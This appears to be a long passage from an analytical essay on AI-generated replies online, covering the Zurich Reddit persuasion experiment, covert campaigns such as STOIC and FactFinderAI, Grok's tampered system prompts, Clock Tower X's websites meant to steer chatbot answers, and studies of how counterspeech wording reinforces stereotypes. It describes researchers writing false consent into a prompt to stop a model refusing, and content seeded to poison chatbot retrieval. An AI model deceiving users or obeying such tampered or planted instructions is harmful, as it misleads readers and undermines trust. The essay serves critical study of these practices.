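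The claim that researchers reviewed comments for harm is much weaker. The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. If a researcher read that and judged it harmless, the review failed to protect people. It evidently also let through false testimony about rape.

The researchers' defence of the profiling, that they had used only broad characteristics and had taken steps to protect privacy, has a similar problem. Their prompt for the profiling model, which 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published, stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although they had done neither. The team presumably added this so that the model would not refuse, which suggests that it expected an objection to the lack of consent.

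### Moderators, Reddit and ethicists reply

The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". They have helped other research teams that asked first. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who had not consented. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts broke Reddit's rule against impersonation by posting plainly false claims such as "I am a black man".

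Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. Lee said that Reddit had not known about the study. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* later quoted a spokesperson as saying that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Both statements can be true, since a platform can spot a suspicious account without knowing who runs it. But the spokesperson's statement qualifies the draft's observation that nobody on the forum ever suspected an AI, because the platform apparently noticed the accounts even if users did not.

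Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, and asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. Losing that trust harms the forum even if the bots persuaded nobody. It also harms honest members, including any Black man who really does oppose Black Lives Matter and now has to convince others that he is not a bot.

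Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, took a more measured view in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She accepts that researchers can sometimes proceed without consent, but only if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. Researchers must also tell people afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She would have required the moderators' permission too, as researchers ask a school before they study its pupils.

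The experiment fails those standards in at least two ways. The team did not ask the moderators, and Hurst thinks the AI's posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. She adds that an ethics committee might not have foreseen that the AI would do this. It is less clear whether another method could have answered the question. Hackenburg, Wagner and their team compared AI with expert humans in nearly 19,000 conversations without deceiving a forum, but their participants were not strangers arguing on Reddit by choice.

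### What the university did

The team had applied to a University of Zurich ethics committee in April 2024, as part of a project on using AI to reduce polarisation. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow the platform's rules. The moderators say the team moved on to personalised arguments without asking for another review.

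The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. When the moderators complained, the university replied that the project leader had received a formal warning, but that the risks were "minimal" and blocking publication would be disproportionate. After the public reaction, the researchers decided not to publish. They offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The committee announced stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

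The university later told Swissinfo that responsibility lay with the researchers, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the experiment only afterwards. It is unclear how this fits with the formal warning. The canton's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo she was concerned about the profiling but did not yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals. The topics listed for her annual report, datenschutz.ch's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, do not include the Reddit study. Neither her office nor Reddit seems to have announced any further action by late 2026, and the researchers have never given their names.

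The case has had more effect on the debate about research. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) uses it to argue that ethics committees can no longer judge such studies alone, because platform rules, privacy law and new AI laws now also apply. Jaidka and Ahmed want future guidelines to ban researchers from impersonating people in forums like r/changemyview. Such a ban would be easy to defend, but it would apply only to researchers.

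## Reply campaigns with hidden or shifting agendas: STOIC, FactFinderAI and Grok

The Zurich researchers hid who was speaking on r/changemyview, but they were not promoting a cause of their own there. STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, hid both who was speaking and who sponsored the replies. From late 2023, it ran hundreds of fake accounts that replied to politicians, journalists and news organisations, often with text from OpenAI's models. Some accounts voiced concern about antisemitism at American universities, while others warned Canadians that Muslims threatened their way of life.

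STOIC's campaign, FactFinderAI and Grok all posted replies to real people under instructions that those people could not see, as Good Neighbours would. None of the three is a counterspeech tool. STOIC's campaign was mostly about the war in Gaza, and its replies often had nothing to do with the posts above them. FactFinderAI is a bot that argued about the same war, and Grok is the chatbot built into X.

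### STOIC's six topics

STOIC used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments and to create fictional personas, according to OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024). It entered details such as an age, a gender and a location, and the model generated a persona with a short biography. STOIC also asked about Israelis who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, but the models refused to supply personal information.

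OpenAI sorted the output into six topics. The accounts criticised UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and what they called radical Islamists in Canada. They accused pro-Palestinian protesters at American universities of promoting antisemitism and terrorism, and portrayed Qatar's investments as a threat to the American way of life. They praised the Histadrut in Hebrew. In May 2024 they began criticising India's ruling party.

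Some accounts changed topics within days. One introduced a persona in its first post, promoted the Canadian campaign in its second and wrote about India in its third, all between 1 and 4 May. The Indian and trade union posts have no obvious connection with Gaza, so STOIC may have been reusing accounts for other clients, though OpenAI names none. Anyone who followed such an account out of concern about antisemitism would then have seen posts about Indian politics.

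The posts about universities looked the most like counterspeech. The fake accounts repeated lines about campuses being unsafe for Jews and linked to a website called The Good Samaritan. *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* (2024), by the Israeli disinformation-tracking group FakeReporter, describes the site in detail. It had a map of American universities, with green dots for those it called safe for Jewish students and red dots for the rest, along with hate-incident counts from unknown sources. Antisemitism at universities was a real problem, and someone who read one of these replies on its own would have had little reason to object.

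The Canadian posts came from a supposed non-profit called United Citizens for Canada. In *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* (2024), DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, traced more than 100 accounts on X, and others on Facebook and Instagram, that promoted the group. Two of the accounts asked Rosemary Barton, chief political correspondent for the broadcaster CBC, whether she had noticed a post about "Sharia in Canada". When United Citizens presented an old photo from India as evidence of what was happening in Canada, four accounts commented on a Hamas flag that wasn't in the photo.

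DFRLab could not tell who was behind United Citizens. FakeReporter later found that its website shared an internet address with another site, which had turned up in a search for a sentence from The Good Samaritan. Source code that the operators had left exposed also referred to a user whose name resembled that of STOIC's co-founder. That user's public code included a basic tool for creating and managing social media accounts. So the same firm was defending one religious minority and attacking another, which only someone who compared the accounts could have noticed.

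### Who paid STOIC

OpenAI and Meta both identified STOIC as the operator, but neither named a client. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and allocated about $2 million to it. Its sources were documents and four current and former members of the ministry. The Times also reported that the accounts focused on American lawmakers, many of them Black Democrats, and urged them to keep funding Israel's military.

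The ministry denied this. A spokesman said that it "does not engage in disinformation campaigns" and that any claim of a connection with STOIC was "without foundation", according to JNS's *J'lem pans 'NYT' story accusing it of covert campaign to influence Congress*. Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* reports that the minister, Amichai Chikli, also denied it and accused FakeReporter of slander. The evidence that STOIC ran the accounts is very strong, because two companies with access to their own records reached that conclusion separately. The evidence of the ministry's involvement is good but depends on one newspaper's sources.

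If the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs and Combating Antisemitism did pay for the replies about universities, it could have posted many of them under its own name. Concealing the sponsor made official concern look like the worries of American students and constituents. FakeReporter thinks this was the strategy, and that the network was meant to make lawmakers think Israel had widespread public support.

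### How few people responded to STOIC

Very few real people noticed STOIC's campaign. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 Facebook Pages and one group that Meta removed. About 500 accounts followed one or more of the Pages, fewer than 100 had joined the group, and about 2,000 followed the Instagram accounts. STOIC appears to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Real users often replied to the campaign's comments by calling them propaganda.

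OpenAI rated the operation's impact 2 on a six-point scale, meaning that it posted on several platforms but no one outside the network significantly amplified it. The Canadian campaign's YouTube channel had one video, with no views. FakeReporter counted more than 40,000 followers across X, Facebook and Instagram, but Meta said many of them may have been bots.

Some replies also had nothing to do with the posts they answered. When Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman, posted about fire safety, a fake account answered, "Hamas is perpetrating the conflict." Another account replied to a post about Donald Trump's taste in music by complaining that Qatar was buying up America. Sometimes two accounts with the same profile picture replied to the same post. According to JNS's summary of the Times report, some accounts that claimed to belong to Black men posted about being middle-aged Jewish women.

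It is unclear how many of these replies a model wrote. Meta judged only that some comments were probably AI-generated, and OpenAI said that none of the covert operations it disrupted that spring had relied on AI alone, according to KQED. A model can easily write an on-topic reply, so the mismatches suggest that STOIC generated comments in bulk and posted them with little regard for what they were answering.

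DFRLab later found another network of more than fifty accounts on X that may have been STOIC's. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) reports that at least twelve of them promoted The Good Samaritan, and that most of the accounts last posted on 28 May 2024, around the time Meta and OpenAI were preparing to expose STOIC. These details suggest a link to STOIC, but DFRLab says it cannot prove one. The network had no more success than STOIC. Its two main hashtags, which accused Qatar of buying America, got 289 and 66 mentions.

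One reply from this second network is more relevant to counterspeech than almost anything else either network posted. The Canadian politician Anthony Housefather had asked four university presidents about antisemitic speech on campus. An account with an invented Canadian persona replied that it was "insane how rapidly extremist Islamists are growing in urban areas". The reply used a post about hostility to Jews to spread fear of Muslims. A reader who was angry about antisemitism could easily have taken it for support.

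### FactFinderAI and its contradictory replies

Unlike STOIC, which stayed on message but sent its replies to the wrong people, FactFinderAI strayed from its message. It was an automated account on X that described itself as a "neutral voice" countering misinformation with "AI-driven facts". By January 2025 it had 3,600 followers and had made about 151,000 replies but only 15 posts of its own, according to The New Arab's *Israeli 'propaganda' AI bot turns itself into 'pro-Palestine machine'* (2025).

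Omer Benjakob of the Israeli newspaper Haaretz did the original investigation, drawing on work by FakeReporter. They found that the account wrote only about the war in Gaza and usually took Israel's side, although its profile claimed neutrality. A typical reply, quoted in L'Orient Today's *When a pro-Israeli bot turns against its own*, called Hamas's control of Gaza a significant threat to Israeli and Palestinian civilians.

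Some of FactFinderAI's replies sided against Israel. When a pro-Israel post celebrated ethnic diversity among Israeli soldiers, it called the soldiers "white colonizers in apartheid Israel". It also urged Germany to recognise a Palestinian state and recommended a Palestinian charity. Middle East Eye's *'White colonizers'* reports that it had supported calls to defund UNRWA but elsewhere praised the agency's "crucial role in providing essential services to Palestinian refugees". On the two-state solution, it proposed "a three- or four-state solution".

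FactFinderAI also denied real events. In one reply, it claimed that Hamas had not killed an Israeli family who died in the attack of 7 October 2023. Replying to a post showing three women whom Hamas was about to release from captivity, it wrote that the hostages in the post were "not accurate" and that those released were children, women and foreign nationals. That sounds like the hostage releases of November 2023, so the model may have been using information more than a year old.

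Nobody has published the bot's instructions, so the reason it attacked its own side is unknown. Its prompt may have told it to correct misinformation in whatever post it was answering. A model with that instruction may dispute even a true post, so its replies to posts that favour Israel will tend to oppose Israel.

A counterspeech system could make the same mistake. If Good Neighbours' bot has to find fault with each comment it answers, it might dispute a comment that defends the Lithuanian families. It might also treat a quoted insult as the commenter's own view.

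These examples show that serious errors occurred, but not how often. Reporters quoted the strangest replies, and no one seems to have checked a random sample. Even if only 1% of the replies were false or took the wrong side, that would be about 1,500. According to Arab News' *Israeli-designed AI bot publishes pro-Palestinian messages* (2025), the bot reportedly dates from the start of the war in October 2023. If it ran continuously from then, it made more than 300 replies a day, and one person reading them all would have had time for little else. Dawn quotes Benjakob blaming a lack of "strong editorial guardrails."

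No one has yet confirmed who ran FactFinderAI. FakeReporter found links to pro-Israel activists, including a woman who works for Act.il, an organisation that campaigns against boycotts of Israel. These links do not show that Act.il or the government ran the bot. Haaretz found that the state had allocated at least 2 million shekels (about $550,000) to AI projects for public diplomacy, including a program that automatically generates pro-Israel comments. The Diaspora Affairs Ministry told the newspaper that it uses AI "to achieve its goals", which does not establish whether it was involved with this account.

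### Grok and the edited prompt

Grok has a much larger audience. It replies under its own name when users tag it, so readers know that the reply comes from an AI made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They may not know what xAI has instructed it to say.

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok produced replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that someone is organising the extermination of the country's white people. Many of the users who received these replies had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast's account asked for a player's statistics and got an answer that brought up the theory.

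xAI explained that someone had changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and had directed it "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company called the change unauthorised and said that it violated xAI's values. Grok itself told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, according to SpaceDaily. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because it can make one up, but this one agrees with the company's.

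One edit could have this effect because the company's software sends the model a standing text, called the system prompt, along with each user's question. Once someone changes that text, the model receives the new version with every later question, even one about baseball, and needs no retraining. The edit to Grok's prompt therefore reached every thread where a user summoned the chatbot, whereas STOIC had to move its accounts from Canada to India one at a time.

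The edit became public because it was so clumsy. If the instruction had taken effect only when someone asked about South Africa, it would have slanted the answers to those questions, and users might have taken them for Grok's ordinary view. In February 2025 users had discovered a more targeted edit to the prompt, which told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said that change was also unauthorised (The Decoder, 2025).

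xAI said that the person responsible in May had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised extra checks, round-the-clock monitoring and public system prompts, which it then posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. It did not say what happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had himself accused the country's politicians of pushing for the genocide of white people. That made many people suspicious, but there is no public evidence that he ordered the change.

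The new checks did not prevent a worse episode on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were often behind anti-white activism. xAI had recently added a line to the published prompt instructing Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. The Decoder reported that xAI removed the line after the posts.

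In a statement on 12 July, xAI apologised and said that an update to code outside the language model had been active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. These told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reply like a human, and to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. xAI concluded that these instructions had led Grok to echo extremist views from the surrounding threads to make its replies engaging.

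If this explanation is right, Grok produced antisemitic replies in July without anyone asking for them, whereas somebody did request the political message in May. The July failure is more worrying for counterspeech because the instructions were fairly ordinary. Tailoring a reply often means matching the tone of the conversation, and an operator who wants replies to sound human might write very similar instructions. In a thread full of insults about Jews or Lithuanians, a model that copies the thread's tone would mostly be imitating hate speech.

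xAI said that it had removed the old code and would publish the new prompt. In November 2025 Grok nevertheless wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. It later acknowledged that this was false, and Paris prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation of X. A published prompt lets outsiders notice some changes, which is a real improvement. But they can't tell from it what the model learned in training, or whether other code adds instructions of its own.

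### Clock Tower X and the articles that chatbots read

An agenda can also get into a reply without the operator's involvement. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and most learned from web pages during training. Someone who publishes enough material where chatbots will pick it up might influence their answers without changing the prompt.

Clock Tower X, an American firm run by Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, has a contract with the Israeli government to try to influence AI chatbots. Parscale registered under the US law on foreign agents in September 2025. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) quotes the contract as describing "a nationwide campaign in the United States to combat antisemitism". The contract also promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The Washington Examiner's *Israel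 funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that Parscale confirmed to the paper that he was using websites to influence ChatGPT and Claude, and defended the work as transparent.

The contract was worth $6 million at first and rose to $9 million in December 2025, according to Sludge (2026). By July 2026, an article on the website of the Quincy Institute (2026), an American foreign policy think tank, put it at $46.5 million. The content has gone well beyond antisemitism. Sludge describes material that presented the killing of Iran's supreme leader as the inevitable outcome of a conflict Iran had started. One of the sites exists to promote military cooperation between the US and Israel. Another, according to the Quincy Institute article, questions the facts about Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian child whom Israeli forces killed in 2024.

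Most of the sites get only a few hundred human visitors a month, but chatbots have cited them. The news site Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the US. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's sites as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited his sites. These tests show that the chatbots retrieved the material, but not that it changed their answers, since Perplexity might have said yes without it. A better test would compare answers to the same questions with and without access to the sites.

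Every site names Clock Tower X and the State of Israel at the bottom of the page, but a chatbot can easily omit this disclosure when it summarises the page. The Intercept (2026) points out that a chatbot user would have to ask for the sources, click through and scroll down to see it.

The Hanover Institute is also trying this approach. According to *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026), the institute, a separate organisation with Israeli backing, published 124 reports on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism in nine days, using technology designed to get chatbots to cite them. That is about 14 reports a day, far more than a small research institute could normally produce.

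This could affect even an honest counterspeaker. Suppose a charity with no connection to the housing company runs its own reply bot and lets it search for facts about the town. The company could publish dozens of articles praising both the estate and the Lithuanian families. The bot might then repeat the company's praise for the estate while the charity believed it was only defending its neighbours. Restricting the model to articles the charity has vetted, as the NGO prompt did, would be a good defence.

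### Who knew, and how far it reached

The cases differ a great deal in how much readers could have found out:

| Case | Who set the agenda | What readers could tell | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOIC | STOIC, reportedly for an Israeli ministry that denies it | Almost nothing, since both the people and the groups were fake | About 500 accounts following its Facebook Pages |
| FactFinderAI | Unconfirmed | That it used AI, but not who ran it | 151,000 replies and 3,600 followers |
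| Grok, May 2025 | Apparently an xAI employee, whom the company has not named | That Grok was xAI's chatbot, but not that someone had edited its prompt | Anyone who summoned it over several hours |
| Clock Tower X | The Israeli government | The sponsor, if they opened the source and scrolled down | A few hundred visitors a month for most sites, plus an unknown number of chatbot users |

These campaigns seem to have persuaded almost no one. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that the company's tools had not significantly increased the audience of any of the covert operations it disrupted in early 2024. Achiya Schatz, who runs FakeReporter and had good reason to stress the danger, called Israel's role in the STOIC campaign "reckless and probably ineffective". Kalla's eight-week experiment with stealth persuasion also found very little effect.

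STOIC's campaign probably changed few minds, because most people never saw it. Likes and followers don't measure persuasion, since a reply can influence people who don't respond to it, and OpenAI warned that its engagement figures might be incomplete because the platforms had already disabled many accounts. The campaign also targeted a small number of lawmakers, whom it could have influenced without a large following, but there is no evidence that it did.

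STOIC's failure may be weak evidence of how a competent operator would do. Its accounts answered a post about fire safety with a slogan about Hamas. The Zurich bots addressed what people had said, and they did well on a forum full of experienced arguers. Models have also improved greatly since early 2024. STOIC's failure is better evidence that fake accounts have trouble finding an audience than that AI-written replies don't work once people read them.

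The known campaigns may also be unrepresentative, because investigators find careless ones more easily. Identical profile pictures and exposed source code, for example, helped expose STOIC. Detection has also become harder in some ways. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence, argues that political attacks on this research have damaged the ability to understand foreign campaigns. Companies are still finding some of them. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes X's first public takedown in years, of a suspected Chinese network of about 200,000 accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that promoted a self-styled "expert community". None of this shows that a more successful campaign exists, but the absence of known successes is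 weaker evidence against one than it looks.

The objection is weakest for Grok and Clock Tower X, because neither had to build an audience. People came to Grok with questions, and Clock Tower X is trying to reach people who already use ChatGPT or Claude. These users have asked for an answer, much as the volunteers in the persuasion experiments had agreed to a conversation, whereas the people the STOIC accounts replied to had done neither. But no one has measured whether Grok or Clock Tower X changed anyone's opinion. Wullman reports that Israel's standing with Americans kept falling in 2026, which does not suggest that the campaigns had great success, though it might have fallen further without them.

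A hidden agenda can also do damage without persuading anyone. Real people correctly called STOIC's comments propaganda. But some Jewish students really were frightened. Because STOIC had posed as Jewish students, these students, like the honest members of r/changemyview, may now have to convince people that they are real.

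## How a reply can strengthen the stereotype it answers

STOIC's operators hid their aims, but an honest counterspeaker can also do harm. Suppose someone comments that women are bad at maths, and a volunteer answers, "Women are just as good as men at maths." In an experiment, reading sentences like this one did not make people less likely to think that boys have more natural talent, compared with people who had read nothing.

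Few studies have measured how such wording affects readers. Most examine only the text of replies, which can show that a reply contains a stereotype but not whether readers came to believe it.

### Six ways to answer a stereotype

*Beyond Denouncing Hate* (Mun, Vianna and colleagues, 2023) draws on psychology and philosophy to define six strategies for answering an implied stereotype. It treats a stereotype as a generic, a statement such as "Women are shallow" that links a group to a quality without specifying how many members have it. The table gives a shortened version of the paper's reply for each strategy. The last column shows how many of 5,191 human comments on r/changemyview used that strategy, and most comments used several.

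| Strategy | Reply to "Women are shallow" | Share of human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Other qualities | Many women are intelligent and profound | 84.8% |
| Outside causes | Sexism and inequality have kept this false idea alive | 66.7% |
| Broadening | Women have all sorts of personalities, like any group | 66.5% |
| Other groups | Many men can be shallow too | 61.4% |
| Counterexamples | Think of women philosophers, scientists and writers | 42.3% |
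| General denouncing | That is an inaccurate and hurtful generalisation | 34.3% |

The team then tested which strategies people find convincing. They chose stereotypes about ten groups, wrote six replies to each stereotype, one per strategy, and asked crowdworkers to pick the two most convincing. Naming other qualities got the most votes overall, followed by broadening, counterexamples and outside causes. Broadening was the most common first choice, and general denouncing was the least common. Preferences also varied by stereotype. For example, nobody chose broadening for the stereotype about feminists.

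The crowdworkers played the part of a content moderator, and the team did not measure whether a reply changed the workers' own view of the group. The comments on r/changemyview come closer to measuring this, because a delta marks a changed mind, but the differences were small. Broadening appeared in 68.8% of the comments that earned a delta and 64.1% of those that did not, while general denouncing appeared in 32.6% and 36.1%. Commenters also chose their own strategies, so the difference in denouncing may arise because people who argue well denounce less.

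The most popular strategy is also risky because it can introduce a new generalization about the group. "Many women are intelligent" is harmless, but "Women are intelligent" generalizes about women as a whole. Mun and colleagues explained this strategy to a model with an example that also generalizes, describing feminists as "inclusive, respectful, and supportive of equality".

### Machine replies in 2023 and since

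The same team asked GPT-4 and Alpaca, a small open model, how to respond to the posts, without telling them about the six strategies. On the r/changemyview posts, 55.6% of GPT-4's replies used general denouncing, compared with 32.6% of the human comments that had earned deltas. Counterexamples appeared in 31.5% of GPT-4's replies, 11.4% of Alpaca's and 43.6% of those human comments.

One post claimed that gay men cannot sustain a committed relationship. A commenter who earned a delta described two close gay friends, both in long-term monogamous relationships. GPT-4 wrote that people's preferences are diverse and warned against perpetuating "harmful stereotypes". Many of the human commenters drew their counterexamples from their own lives. A model has no personal experience to draw on, so it would need to find public examples or invent some, as the Zurich bots did.

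Some of these figures were shaky even in 2023. GPT-4 did the labelling, and the researchers checked it against 200 examples they labelled themselves. It was fairly good at spotting counterexamples, with an F1 score of 0.73 (1 would be perfect). For general denouncing it scored 0.46, hardly better than the 0.44 it would have got by labelling every example the same way. The shortage of counterexamples is therefore a more reliable finding than the excess of denouncing.

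The shortage also depends on what the models are compared with. The team had GPT-4 answer a second set of posts, which were short and openly hateful. Every strategy appeared more often in GPT-4's replies than in the reference replies, and GPT-4 averaged 4.24 strategies per reply, against 1.87. A model had drafted most of the reference replies, and charity staff had edited the drafts.

Later models seem to denounce only slightly more than people do. *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared real Twitter replies to offensive comments with replies from several models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. Denouncing made up 12.6% of the strategies in the models' replies and 10.0% of those in the human replies. The models presented facts somewhat more often (13.7% against 10.0%) and were hostile much less often (6.9% against 16.0%), but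 their replies were less varied. These percentages are shares of all the strategies used, so they are not directly comparable with the 2023 figures, and the study did not count counterexamples separately. The models are also old by late 2026 standards. The 2023 results are best read as a record of what GPT-4 did at the time.

### A safety instruction weakened the arguments

Models may write vague denunciations partly because developers make them cautious. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B, a small open model, answer 227 messages from a white supremacist forum, both with and without a safety instruction. The instruction began "Always assist with care, respect, and truth."

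Seventeen volunteers rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5. Replies written under the instruction averaged 3.04 for cogency (the amount and logic of the supporting arguments), while the others averaged 3.38 (p = 0.017). Both kinds scored 4.59 for suitable, polite style. The instruction therefore seemed to weaken the replies' arguments without making them more civil. However, cogency was the only one of four ratings that differed significantly, and correcting for four tests would raise its p-value to about 0.07.

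This experiment tested the effect of prompts, not safety training, which changes the model itself. The team chose an early version of Mistral because it appeared to have had no safety training. It gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 dangerous requests, compared with 20 for the next version. The result suggests that an operator who tells a model to be respectful and positive may get replies that call for a more just society but never explain why the hateful claim is wrong.

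A more direct reply has its own risks. One message in the study said that no amount of aid would civilise "these people". The cautious reply mostly condemned it. The reply without the instruction made a better argument, but it put the stereotype into plainer words than the original message did. It began, "The argument that black people are uncivilized is not supported by scientific evidence".

### Four replies to "Women are bad at maths"

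A reply can reinforce a stereotype in at least four ways. Each of these invented replies shows one of them:

| Reply | What it asserts | What it also implies |
|---|---|---|
| "It's a myth that women are bad at maths." | The claim is false | Many people believe the claim |
| "Women are just as good as men at maths." | Women and men do equally well | Men set the standard |
| "Women do well at maths because they're more careful than men." | Women do well | They succeed through care more than talent, and men are careless |
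| "Women are good at maths." | Women in general do well | Ability comes from being a woman, so a woman who struggles is odd |

All four are friendly to women, and the evidence that they do harm varies a good deal.

### Repeating the claim in order to deny it

The first reply repeats the stereotype and offers nothing to replace it. A reader who had never thought about women and maths has now read the stereotype, and might remember it better than the denial.

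There is little direct evidence that counterspeech strengthens the stereotypes it answers. *Cross-linguistic evidence for gender as a prominence feature* mentions negation in a discussion of how sentence structures can help maintain stereotypes, but this does not show that readers of a denial come to believe what it denies.

Research suggests that correcting a false claim usually doesn't strengthen belief in it. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Mun and colleagues cite it as evidence that fact-checks improve people's beliefs. In the ADL study, the chatbot had to discuss antisemitic conspiracy theories at length to argue against them, yet belief in them fell. A false claim can still influence people after a correction, but this means the correction worked incompletely, not that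 it backfired by making people believe the claim more than before.

The objection is therefore largely right, and counterspeakers need not be afraid to name the claim they are answering. But this may not apply to every reply, because successful corrections usually include evidence and "It's a myth" has none. The people in the ADL study also already believed the theory, whereas a bystander may first encounter a stereotype in the reply itself. The wording of a denial may also do harm, even if repeating the claim is safe.

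### Making the other group the standard

The second reply has the best evidence of an effect on readers. In *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, Chestnut and Markman (2018) gave American adults a short summary of real research that had found no gender difference in maths scores among about seven million pupils. The versions differed only in the wording of three sentences. Some people read that girls do as well as boys, some that boys do as well as girls, and some that girls and boys do equally well, while a baseline group read nothing.

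Each participant then had to say either which gender is naturally more skilled or which has to work harder. The researchers counted "girls have to work harder" as saying that boys are naturally more skilled. A second experiment did the same with verbal ability, where the usual stereotype favours girls. Each group had 128 people.

| What people read | Credited boys with more natural ability at maths | Credited girls with more natural verbal ability |
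|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 80% |
| Girls are as good as boys | 71% | 62% |
| Boys are as good as girls | 32% | 86% |
| Girls and boys are equally good | 52% | 63% |
| Boys and girls are equally good | 53% | 70% |

People had to choose either girls or boys, so a group that believed in equality would split about evenly. The statement "Girls and boys are equally good" produced almost exactly that split for maths. "Girls are as good as boys" left the stereotype that boys are better unchanged, despite evidence of equality from seven million test scores.

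Chestnut and Markman attribute this to how people make comparisons. "Zebras are like horses" sounds more natural than "Horses are like zebras" because people expect the second item, the reference point, to be the more typical one. When the comparison is about ability, they expect the reference point to be the more able one.

The wording made a good correction ineffective, but the experiment does not show that it made anyone more prejudiced. Although the paper says that such sentences can "backfire", the rise from 67% to 71% was not significant. Participants may also have been guessing what the summary's author believed, instead of reporting a change in their own beliefs.

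Later work suggests that wording can create a stereotype where none existed. In *Just as good*, Chestnut, Zhang and Markman (2021) told 288 adults and 337 children about invented abilities, in sentences such as "Girls are as good as boys at trewting". Both age groups inferred that the gender named second was naturally better. In *Gesture counteracts gender stereotypes conveyed through subtle linguistic cues*, Qian, Goldin-Meadow and Bian (2025) found the same in children aged 8 to 11, who favoured the gender named second in 61% of trials. The preference disappeared when the speaker held both hands at the same height while saying the sentence, a cue that written replies lack.

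A human reviewer would probably not notice the problem. In a third experiment, Chestnut and Markman asked people whether "Girls do just as well as boys at math" is biased against girls, on a scale from −100 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely yes). Sentences of this type averaged −44 and evenly worded ones averaged −71, so people sensed a difference but considered both fair. Attention to the wording may help, though. Doherty concludes in the student thesis *"Girls Are as Good as Boys" Implies Boys Are Better* that the effect appears only when people are not explicitly aware of it.

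An operator can easily fix this by telling the model to write "women and men do equally well". The same change would help with groups other than women. "Lithuanians are as public-spirited as the rest of us" makes the rest of the town the standard, and "us" excludes the Lithuanians.

### Replacing an insult with a compliment

The third reply praises women for being careful. The line about Lithuanians being the hardest-working people in town makes the same mistake.

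Praise for effort can sound like a polite way of denying talent. Chestnut and Markman describe earlier research in which people learned that two students had done equally well but one had worked harder. Most adults concluded that the student who worked harder had less natural ability. Someone who already doubts that women are good at maths could accept everything in the third reply without changing their mind.

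A compliment to one group can insult another. Fraker argues in *Social Kind Generics and the Dichotomizing Perspective* that a generic about one social group often implies a contrast, so that "women are emotional" suggests men are not. By the same logic, calling women careful suggests that men are careless, and praising Lithuanians as hardworking hints that everyone else is lazy. Fraker makes a philosophical argument about meaning and does not measure what readers infer.

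Flattering stereotypes can also burden the people they describe. Mun and colleagues cite a 2000 paper in which Cheryan and Bodenhausen discuss how positive stereotypes can threaten intellectual performance and describe "model minority" status as a psychological hazard. None of the studies covered here showed readers flattering counterspeech and then measured whether they stereotyped the group more, so the case against it is plausible but relies on related research.

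### Treating the group as all alike

The reply "Women are good at maths" contradicts the stereotype that women are bad at maths, but it still treats women as if they all had the same ability.

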